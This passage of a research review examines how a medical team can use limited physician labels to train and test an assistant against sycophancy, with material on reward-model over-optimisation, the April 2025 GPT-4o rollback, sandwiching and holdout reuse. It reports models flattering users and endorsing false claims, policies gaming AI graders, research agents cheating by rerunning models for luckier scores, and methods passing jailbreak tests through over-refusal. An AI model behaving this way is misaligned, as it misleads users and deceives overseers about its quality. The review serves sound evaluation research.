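Restarting takes computing time but no expert time, so it suits a team that is short of physicians. The gains levelled off after about three rounds. By then the simulated labeller had supplied roughly 3,000 comparisons, the same number as the medical team can obtain. However, the policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models at most 160 million, so the number may not apply to larger models.

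### Written feedback and bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model to predict the expert's scores without seeing the critiques. It had as many samples as the heavy version, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update, whereas the heavy version ran for 800 steps between updates. New scores brought the reward model back into agreement with the expert each time, but the two soon diverged again.

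Training on critiques without scores also worked. The researchers gave the reward model a story and the expert's critique and had it write its own assessment. They threw out assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the reward model to write the remaining ones from the story alone. With the ultra-light sample counts, this recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on critiques and scores together. An expert who finds it hard to score an answer could explain what is wrong with it instead.

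However, the scores-only model differed from the others in more than the feedback. It produced a number directly from an added output layer, while the others wrote out their reasoning before grading. Some of their advantage may come from the reasoning, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the feedback. It also didn't include picks between two responses, which the medical team planned to buy.

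Critiques may plausibly help because they explain why a response is better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) considers reward models that write a critique before choosing the better of two responses, and argues that rewarding only a correct choice does not teach them to reason well. In the antibiotics example, a reward model might pick the correction because it is longer, and a bare label would still mark that choice as correct. A physician's note that antibiotics don't act on viruses rules out length as the reason the correction is better.

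Other work also finds gains from written feedback. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, trained policies on written feedback and matched a standard reinforcement learning method on summarisation with 20% of the samples. *EnGRICH* (2026) draws general criteria from human critiques and applies them to comparisons that have only a preference label. This improved results on seven reward-model tests. The medical team might similarly draw criteria from a few hundred critiques by physicians and apply them to its 200,000 ordinary comparisons.

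But critiques take longer than picks. If a physician needs twice as long to write a critique as to make a pick, 1,500 critiques take as much time as 3,000 picks. The experiment does not show which would help the team more, because its expert could write a long critique with almost no extra effort.

### Choosing samples and updating more often

For the prompting methods, Ye and Benton compared three ways to choose graded examples. They picked examples at random, those on which the reward model's repeated grades varied most, or those on which its grades differed most from the expert's. Neither targeted rule improved agreement with the expert, at the start or after training.

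The experiment was a narrow test of active learning, because the researchers chose five or ten examples for a prompt from a pool of about 100 and did not test which responses to use for fine-tuning. Picking examples by disagreement also saved no expert effort, because the expert had to grade the whole pool before anyone could see the disagreements.

Selection did help in a different design. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 labels. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the method requested a label for the pair on which 100 small networks' predictions of the preference varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy did as well as one trained the usual way on 200,000, which means collecting all the labels on the starting policy's responses and then fitting the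 reward model once. Frequent updating helped by itself, and choosing the pairs helped further.

The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these results do not show what would happen with physicians either. The simulated preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which helps a learner that assumes that formula. Simulated labels also arrive immediately, whereas physicians would need to supply 3,000 labels in 47 batches. At half an hour per label, ten physicians would delay training by more than three hours per batch. A few large batches would be much easier to organise.

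Earlier work tested the simpler idea of training a grader on a small number of expert labels and using it to label everything else. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, used GPT as the expert and Llama-2 7B as the policy. With 1,700 expert judgements of the policy's own responses, they trained a grader that labelled about nine times as many preference pairs. Training the policy on those pairs raised its scores on an instruction-following test and an exam-question test by about one point. Training it directly on the expert's judgements raised them by less than 0.1 points.

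Chen and colleagues also found that picking a varied set of items added a few tenths of a point on the exam questions. More judgements did not reliably help. With random selection, instruction-following improved by 1.4 points with 1,200 judgements and 0.9 with 4,800, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. They ran only one round, so they never trained the grader on the trained policy's responses.

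### What 3,000 labels would cover

The ultra-light version needs 3,000 samples for its first fit, and a single update would bring the total to 4,500. The medical team would use all its labels before the first update, leaving none to check whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. The team would have enough labels for the rubric method, but that method recovered only about a third of the gap on one task and did no better than the original instructions on the other.

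A smaller first batch of labels might not work. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story reward model on a small number of samples, it agreed with the expert less than the same model did with only a prompt. Agreement rose above the prompted model's level only with more samples and repeated passes over them, so they recommend a large initial batch. They trained the ultra-light version for nine passes over its data and the larger versions for three. A team that wanted to begin with 1,500 labels and keep the rest for later rounds should first check that the fine-tuned reward model beats the prompted one.

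The team may need fewer samples than the experiment did, because its physicians mainly have to correct one bias in an existing reward model, which is probably easier than teaching a model a critic's taste in fiction.

Both of the experiment's reward models agreed with the expert to some extent before any feedback, so training against them helped at first. But on prompts where the user is wrong, the medical team's reward model rewards agreeing with the user, while physicians prefer correcting them. Its scores on those prompts probably correlate negatively with physicians' judgements, so training would make the policy worse from the first step. An average over all prompts could hide this, because only a tenth of the comparisons contain false claims. The team should therefore measure the correlation separately on those prompts and correct the reward model before training begins, either with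 fresh labels or with a penalty for agreeing with the user.

### From a model expert to human experts

Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds, on two tasks. They report that differences between methods were large compared with the variation between runs, though runs that differed only in their seed still diverged noticeably. The gap between 8% and 80% on stories is therefore believable, but the gap between 35% and 39% on plans could be chance.

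A larger concern is that Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. Its repeated scores for the same story varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100, whereas several physicians would also differ from one another in what they value. Opus both supplied the feedback and measured the result, so a policy that learned to get high scores from Opus would count as a success whether or not human readers liked its stories.

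Human readers might well disagree. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed sections from good academic papers and had AI models write replacements. Two leading models preferred the replacements to the human originals 63.5–84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a rubric written by an AI model, the AI version scored higher every time. The judges were newer and the kind of writing was different, but the results show that a strong model's preferences can differ systematically from an expert's.

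Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human experts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial comparison. In it, an AI model inferred a rubric from reviewers' comments and then used it to predict comments on new documents. On two tasks with comments from real reviewers, the rubric raised the accuracy score by an average of about 0.6 points out of 10. On one of these, research proposals, the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42. On seven tasks where an AI model had written the comments to match a known rubric, the average gain was about 2.4 points. One of the human tasks had little room for improvement because it started at 8.0, but the pattern still suggests that methods which learn quickly from an AI expert may learn more slowly from people.

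Two other projects trained without new expert labels and used people only to evaluate the result. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, much like those in Ye and Benton's second task. They extracted rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the starting model used them to grade the plans. Human experts then spent 225 hours evaluating the plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the research goals.

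Li and colleagues learned rubrics from existing expert writing by finding criteria on which the human text scored higher than the model's. They trained the policy on these rubrics, and for academic papers they repeated the process against the improved policy. In small blind comparisons, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model to the original by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories.

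The medical team could do something similar with answers that physicians have already written, and save its 3,000 labels for cases those answers don't cover. But the method helped much less with Wikipedia articles, where the model was given only a title and a section heading. Its score rose from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where the human text scores 10, while larger models without this training scored as high as 8.9. The gain was probably small because the model had to supply the facts itself, and a rubric couldn't provide facts it had never learned. So the team should check that its policy has learned the relevant medicine before paying physicians to improve the reward.

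## Reserving expert labels for held-out sycophancy evaluation

Training on expert labels can fail even when the team's usual metrics look good, as in the earlier example of hedged agreement and in Ye and Benton's experiment. The team discovers such failures only when experts judge the trained policy's own answers.

The strongest case for a held-out test is that, without one, the medical team can't tell whether weighting the labels, choosing pairs by disagreement or penalising agreement helped, so it can't choose among them or know when to stop.

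The test also costs training less than one might expect. Under the simple model used earlier for dilution, counting all 3,000 physicians' labels three times produced a policy that agreed with 5% of false claims. If the team holds back 400 labels, the predicted rate rises to 10%, and counting the remaining 2,600 three and a half times brings it back to about 5%. But these predictions assume that the reward model applies what it learns to every prompt. If it learned only about the prompts that physicians had labelled, the policy would go on agreeing 98% of the time elsewhere. A few dozen held-out labels can tell 10% from 98%, while another 400 training labels would leave the team guessing. (Telling 10% from 15% takes far more.)

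### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test is useful only if it covers the right behaviour and somebody acts on the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known release of a sycophantic model, in which neither condition was met.

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

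Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Staff who knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour also spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

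OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding back the update, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

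OpenAI now says the launch was the wrong decision. The episode is good evidence that a large set of tests can miss sycophancy if none of them measures it. It is weaker evidence about how to divide expert labels, because OpenAI already had expert judgements of the finished model and overruled them.

Lambert's explanation in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) is that researchers are deeply inclined to trust measurements over a gut feeling, and he estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release. He also thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded its tests. If he is right, the testers' time would have had more effect if they had used it to produce a number. For example, a finding that the new version endorses 30% of false beliefs, up from 12%, is much harder to dismiss than a feeling that the model is off.

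New York Times reporting makes this less convincing. According to that reporting, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone explicitly warned that the version was too sycophantic, and management approved it because users came back more often. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, management had already dismissed a clear warning and might also have dismissed a poor score on a held-out sycophancy evaluation.

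Under either account, the medical team should decide before it runs the test which result would stop a release. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

The episode also leaves open whether better training labels would have helped more than a better test. The problem started in the reward, and giving expert judgements more weight there might have prevented the behaviour the testers noticed.

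### Keeping the experts for the final check

A research design called sandwiching takes experts out of training. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) bases it on tasks that specialists can do but current models and unaided non-specialists can't. The non-specialists try to get good answers from the model using a method the researchers want to test, such as questioning it closely or having two copies debate. They can't consult the specialists, who judge only the outcome. If the specialists approve of the answers, the method has worked without expert supervision. Such a method would be very important for supervising models that know more than any available expert.

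In a first experiment, people answered questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, and others were about long passages that the participants had limited time to read. People using the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it. Both question sets come with answer keys, which were used in place of specialists' judgments.

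A medical version of sandwiching would have ordinary raters train the policy with the help of AI tools and reference books, then have physicians judge how it handles false claims. If the policy did well, that would show the team could train it without physicians. But sandwiching is meant to answer a research question, and a team that has to release a safe assistant has no reason to withhold physicians' knowledge from training if that knowledge would help. The separation between training and evaluation also weakens if the raters change their method after each verdict and try again, because the physicians are then guiding the training, though each round gives the raters very little information.

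### Whether to train on the test signal

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a good test should ever become part of training. To illustrate the argument for keeping it out, suppose that 10% of the training recipes a team might try would produce a good model, and that its test classifies 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones correctly. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones would pass. So if the team discards every model that fails and tries another recipe at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being good. Finding one that passes takes five or six attempts on average.

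Suppose the team adds the test to the training objective instead. If a small change would let a bad model pass, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is good falls back to 10%. Discarding models that fail doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't change the models that pass.

The reply is that training on a test may also produce more good models. What matters is the combination of two quantities, which Bayes' rule multiplies together:

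$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the odds that training produces a good model. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how well the test still separates good models from bad ones. It starts at 0.9/0.1 = 9.

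| Use of the test | Good models before testing | Likelihood ratio | Good models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to reject models | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| In training, which only teaches models to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| In training, which helps a little | 20% | 2 | 33% |
| In training, which helps a lot | 40% | 2 | 57% |

If training cuts the test's likelihood ratio to 2, it has to raise the share of good models to one third to match rejection alone. If training makes the test worthless, it has to raise that share to one half.

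The disagreement is about how much a signal improves models and how easily they can get around it, both of which should differ between signals. As the hedging example showed, models can easily get around an AI grader that checks for open agreement, and training against it could leave it with little power to detect sycophancy. Physicians who read whole answers are harder to fool, so training on their labels should produce more good models and do less damage to a later test by physicians.

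The case for rejection also depends on attempts succeeding or failing independently, which is unlikely when they share a base model, most of their data and the same staff. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the team's attempts produce good models and a 90% chance that none do. A team that keeps trying until something passes will always get a pass eventually, so the pass leaves its chance of having a good model at 10%. A pass on the first attempt would still raise that chance to 50%, but a failure followed by a pass would leave it at 10%. After a failure, the team should therefore change the recipe instead of running it again.

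Rejecting a trained model is also expensive. A team that can afford only one full training run has no other model to use if that one fails, so it gains more from using labels to improve the run than from reserving them for a test. A weak test helps little however the team uses it. If only 1% of models are good and they pass twice as often as bad ones, about 2% of the passing models are good.

### New items and new kinds of judgement

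The medical team can train on most of its physicians' labels and test on the rest. The simplest split is by item, with physicians comparing answers to some false claims for training and judging answers to different false claims for the test. This test would detect a policy that had learned only the claims in its training data, or one that exploited reward-model errors that physicians can recognise.

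But the split can't reveal a fault that the physicians' task doesn't cover. If every label concerns a single reply, neither the training data nor the test shows whether the assistant gives in when the user objects. If physicians tend to overrate answers that sound confident, they will reward confidence in both training and the test. To find such faults, the team has to reserve a whole kind of judgement for the test. It could train on comparisons of single replies and test on conversations in which the user objects three times. It could also have other physicians check each factual claim against clinical guidelines, without asking which answer they prefer.

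In the GPT-4o update, part of the new reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged its A/B tests by the same ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. The A/B tests brought in new conversations, but users were still judging by what they liked, so a model that had learned to please them would be likely to do well. Staff testers applied a different standard, and some of them noticed a problem.

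Much research on sycophancy holds out questions but not kinds of sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains on multiple-choice questions in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. It tests on questions from MMLU, which is not one of the training sources, and the user again suggests an answer. A good result shows that the model resists this kind of suggestion on questions it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't show whether the model flatters people or backs down in an argument.

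OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, raises the same issue. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning version, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, measured on random samples of real responses, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The similar drops suggest that the improvement extended beyond the test conversations. But OpenAI does not say whether the same grader produced the training reward and both measurements. If it did, all three would miss any form of sycophancy that the grader fails to detect, and a sample of expert judgements would be the way to check.

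Such gaps are likely because the forms of sycophancy are only loosely related. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the parts of Syco-bench, which test whether a model takes the user's side, mirrors their views, judges a view differently depending on whose it is, or accepts delusions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it, how often it repeats the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

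A single combined score would hide these differences. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same score may fail for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because it avoids conflict, and that the same fix may not work for both. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* warns against assuming that progress on one measure carries over to another. It adds that existing tests built on natural conversations mostly cover agreement, so there is no comparable test for praise.

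Measured sycophancy also depends on wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which it changed substantially when users asked a question instead of making an assertion. The physicians' test should therefore include false beliefs that users state outright, ask about and imply. Since a label for one form of sycophancy gives little information about the others, the team should also set aside some labels for forms it hasn't trained on.

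### Training on one sycophancy test and checking with another

The best available experiment on transfer is in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on a few tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. The agents knew which tests they were working on but never saw the test questions.

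For sycophancy, the researchers used Qwen3.5-2B. The agents saw scores from two parts of SycophancyEval, which cover factual answers and feedback on users' work, and from ELEPHANT, applied here to personal disputes where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers never told the agents about the held-out test, the false-premise part of SYCON-Bench, in which the user keeps pushing back over several turns. The researchers then ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents new situations, holds conversations of up to five turns with the tested model and scores the tested model's worst behaviour.

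The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for sycophancy and for all nine other behaviours. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods also did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length. So training aimed at some forms of sycophancy can reduce another form. But even on the tests the agents were working on, the best method closed only about 26% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

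A second sycophancy run shows why the untouched test was necessary. In this run, Chen and colleagues allowed the agents to try only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The winning method scored higher than the ordinary run's winner on the agents' tests, but it did worse under the Petri audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. A team that looked only at the tests it was training for would have picked the wrong method. This comparison covers only two runs, so it doesn't establish how often such a reversal happens.

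Tuning on one test alone transferred much worse when Chen and colleagues tried it for two other behaviours. One was prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it is reading. The best method closed 71% of the gap on the one test the agents could see, but 2% on one unseen test and −12% on another. The other was giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Three groups of agents each worked on a different test, and each group's best method made almost no difference on average to results on the tests that group hadn't seen.

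Some of the jailbreak methods raised their scores by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that did not. Similarly, a model could score well on a sycophancy test in which every user is wrong by always disagreeing, so the physicians' test also needs users who are right.

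Chen and colleagues also audited four methods from different points in the rankings for deception and for prompt injection. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top method 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points and the top method by 6.6. Four methods per behaviour are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that the last gains on a familiar test may bring little improvement elsewhere.

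For the medical team, this suggests tuning against several cheap tests at once and using physicians' labels to test for a form of sycophancy that those tests don't cover. The evidence is limited because the sycophancy experiment used a small model, AI models did the auditing and scoring, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

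### How repeated use wears out a test

Chen and colleagues used even their held-out tests to choose which of the leading methods to study further. Choosing methods by their test scores inflates the scores of those chosen, even if no test item enters the training data. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the Petri audit, which played no part in the choice, as the real test of those methods.

Suppose the medical team produces twenty versions of its assistant, all of which endorse 20% of false claims, and tests each on 300 prompts. Chance typically shifts each measured rate by about 2.3 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the twenty will show a rate of about 16%. The team would pick that version and announce an improvement, but a fresh test would show about 20%. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents exploited this kind of chance variation deliberately. Of the 39 methods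 in which the researchers caught cheating, 26 simply reran the same model to get a luckier score.

Bigger errors arise when each result influences what the team does next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed related to the label in the training data, kept those that the held-out data confirmed, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. On the same held-out data, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate, because it added up 500 small correlations that had occurred by chance.

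Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst asks for a measurement, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the analyst gets only the training result.
4. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out result with noise added, and this uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, the algorithm stops answering.

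The analyst learns very little about the held-out data unless the training result is misleading. For $m$ measurements, each accurate to within $\tau$, with an overall chance $\beta$ of failure and a budget of $B$, the number of held-out examples needed grows as

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right) \cdot \min\left\{B,\; \sqrt{B \ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}.$$

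Because $m$ appears only inside logarithms, the analyst can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Analysts who want a held-out answer to every question need more data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an efficient method whose data requirement grows with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions need twice as many examples. No efficient method can do much better for arbitrary questions.

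Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the coin-flip experiment, but a team with 3,000 labels has too few for its formal guarantee. With the constants from Dwork and colleagues' proof, twenty measurements accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, would require about 1.1 million held-out labels. The proof is very conservative, and they used much looser settings in the experiment, but even there they had 10,000 held-out examples. The medical team can still follow the same principle by using the physicians' test rarely and revealing as little as possible each time.

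Repeatedly using a test during ordinary development seems to cause less overfitting than the worst case suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents repeatedly improve models on eight tasks, one of which was training a reward model on HH-RLHF. The agents did at least as well when they learned only whether each new model beat the previous best as when they saw its full score. Serious overfitting appeared when the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. In that setting, the validation score was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

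These results come from tests with at least 5,000 examples for nearly every task, far more than physicians could supply. Bertran and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 examples and up to 50 yes-or-no answers, measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of the truth for the first model and within 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With 300 examples, the same formula gives margins of about 10 and 19 points. An expert test of that size can support only a few rounds of decisions before the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

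A test that reports more detailed results can be reliably reused fewer times. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies tests that report several criteria, which different users may weight differently. With a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed to keep track of the best model grows only with the logarithm of the number of models submitted. But if the number of criteria grows even logarithmically with the number of models, the required test size grows with the square root of the number of models.

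They also attacked four public benchmarks by submitting thousands of random mixtures of two models and combining the ones that seemed to do well. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score, the attack produced a system that came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials on average. When it also revealed results by task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the rate was 95%. No medical team would make thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in normal development. Still, a sycophancy test that reports separate rates for ten medical subjects and four forms of sycophancy has forty results that could each show an apparent improvement. The team should choose one main result in advance and stop testing on any items it has examined in detail to diagnose errors.

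### What a fresh test costs

Dwork and colleagues note that, before their algorithm, the only known safe approach was to collect a new held-out set whenever earlier results had influenced the next question. For the medical team, a new set of 300 labels takes 90 to 150 hours of physicians' time, which costs $18,000 to $30,000 at $200 an hour. If the team reserves 900 of its 3,000 labels, it can run three tests, each on a new set.

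Reusing the old prompts saves less work than reusing a multiple-choice exam would, because physicians have to read the new answers that each version of the assistant writes. Their verdicts on whether the users' claims are true can be reused, however, and an AI judge can use them to score later versions. Replacing worn-out prompts therefore mostly requires physicians to judge new claims, which is quicker than reading new answers.

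The team can also train on old test labels once it has finished with that test, although it can't test on labels it has already used for training. It could train its first version on 2,100 labels, test it on 300, and add those 300 to the training data for the second version. After a second test on 300 new labels, the third version would have 2,700. Most of the reserved labels would eventually be used for training, so the main drawback of testing is the delay. The labels may even be more useful by then, because they describe a trained policy's answers.

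The drawback is that two test sets may differ in difficulty, so a lower rate on the second could just mean that its false claims were easier to spot. To check, the team can run the old and new versions of the assistant on the same fresh prompts and have physicians judge both sets of answers without knowing which version wrote them. This doubles the number of answers to read, so a team that wants a fair comparison at every release can test only about half as many prompts with the same physician time.

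## How many expert labels an evaluation needs when an AI judge does most of the scoring

The size of a fresh test depends on what the team wants to learn from it. If physicians read $n$ randomly chosen replies to false claims and find that a share $p$ go along with the claim, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 300 expert labels and a measured sycophancy rate of 10%, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 7% and 13%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

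Comparing two versions of the assistant is harder because both rates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, physicians must label

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

replies from each version. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 labels per version. Telling 10% from 13% takes about 1,770, or 3,540 for both, which is more than the team's whole supply.

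Running both versions on the same prompts reduces the number, because only the prompts on which they differ count toward the comparison. Suppose the new version stops going along with the user on 5% of prompts and starts doing so on another 2%, lowering the rate from 13% to 10%. About 600 prompts would then be enough, but physicians would still have to read 1,200 replies, 40% of the supply, for a single comparison.

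### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert labels

An AI judge can score thousands of replies for the price of one physician's label. More scores reduce the random error in the judge's average but not its bias. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses expert labels to estimate the bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge flags 24% of an assistant's 10,000 replies as sycophantic. Physicians read 300 other replies and flag 11% of them, while the judge flags 25% of the same 300. The judge overstates the rate by 14 points on those 300, so the estimated rate for the assistant is 24 − 14 = 10%.

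Let $f$ be the judge's verdict on a reply and $y$ the expert's, each 1 for sycophantic and 0 for acceptable. With $N$ replies that only the judge reads and $n$ that both read, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j).$$

This is right on average however biased the judge is, but it can be noisy. If the judge's verdicts have little to do with the experts', the difference $y - f$ varies more than $y$ does, and the team would have done better to ignore the judge. A refinement therefore multiplies every judge verdict by a weight $\lambda$. When judge scores are so plentiful that their average is practically exact, the variance is

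$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-\lambda f)}{n} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,f) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{n}.$$

The best weight is $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. Substituting it gives

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's verdicts. Experts alone would give $\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$, so the judge makes each expert label worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 300 labels worth 400, and a correlation of 0.7 makes them worth about 590. Scoring more replies with the same judge cannot raise the gain above this.

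### Why the gain rarely exceeds a factor of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method can do better than this when verdicts are yes or no and the labelled items are a random sample. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is at least one half but no higher than the tested model's success rate, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

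The medical team's score is the percentage of replies in which the assistant doesn't go along with a false claim. If its sycophancy rate is 10%, its score is 90%, and the limit applies to any judge that agrees with physicians on 90% of replies or fewer. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are sycophantic replies. Suppose that in every 100 replies it catches all ten sycophantic ones and wrongly flags ten others. Half of its flags are then false alarms, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels.

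A judge that is more accurate than the tested model can exceed the factor-of-two limit. If it makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is $2/\varepsilon$. When the assistant errs on 10% of replies, a judge that errs on 5% could in principle quadruple the value of the labels. But the judge needs to be more accurate as the assistant improves. At a sycophancy rate of 2%, it would have to agree with physicians more than 98% of the time to exceed a factor of two.

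Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, using one model's answers in place of the answer key to grade another model. The largest possible gain stayed below two except when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot replies and GPT-4 acted as the judge, the gain also stayed below two, though it came close for some models. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no always helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this raised the gain slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but not for models about as strong as the judge or stronger.

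The theorem matters most when judging is about as hard as doing the task. A team can make judging easier by telling the judge which claims are false. *Talked Out of the Truth* showed its judges the correct answer, and its results suggest that this helps a great deal. On 200 items, a judge agreed with individual human annotators 95.5–97% of the time on whether the final answer was sycophantic (kappa 0.90–0.93). If a judge were right about 95.5% of both sycophantic and acceptable replies, each expert label would be worth 2.7 labels used without a judge at a 10% sycophancy rate. Physicians may therefore make better use of their time by judging claims than by judging the same number of replies.

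### How sycophancy studies have checked their judges

Most recent studies of sycophancy report how well their judge agrees with a few human raters, then use the judge's raw scores. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o decide whether replies to accounts of personal conflicts suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Three of the researchers also labelled 300 replies. GPT-4o matched their majority verdict 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63, while the researchers matched one another 75.2% of the time.

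By the usual standards this is a good result. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, which is what we would expect if about half of the replies were sycophantic. In a sample like that, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is about 0.63, and each human label is as informative as 1.7 labels would be without the judge. The same judge would be much less useful where sycophancy is rare. For the table, the judge is assumed to correctly score 81.5% of both sycophantic and acceptable replies.

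| True sycophancy rate | Rate the judge reports | What 300 expert labels are worth with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 497 |
| 30% | 37% | 466 |
| 10% | 25% | 371 |
| 5% | 22% | 338 |

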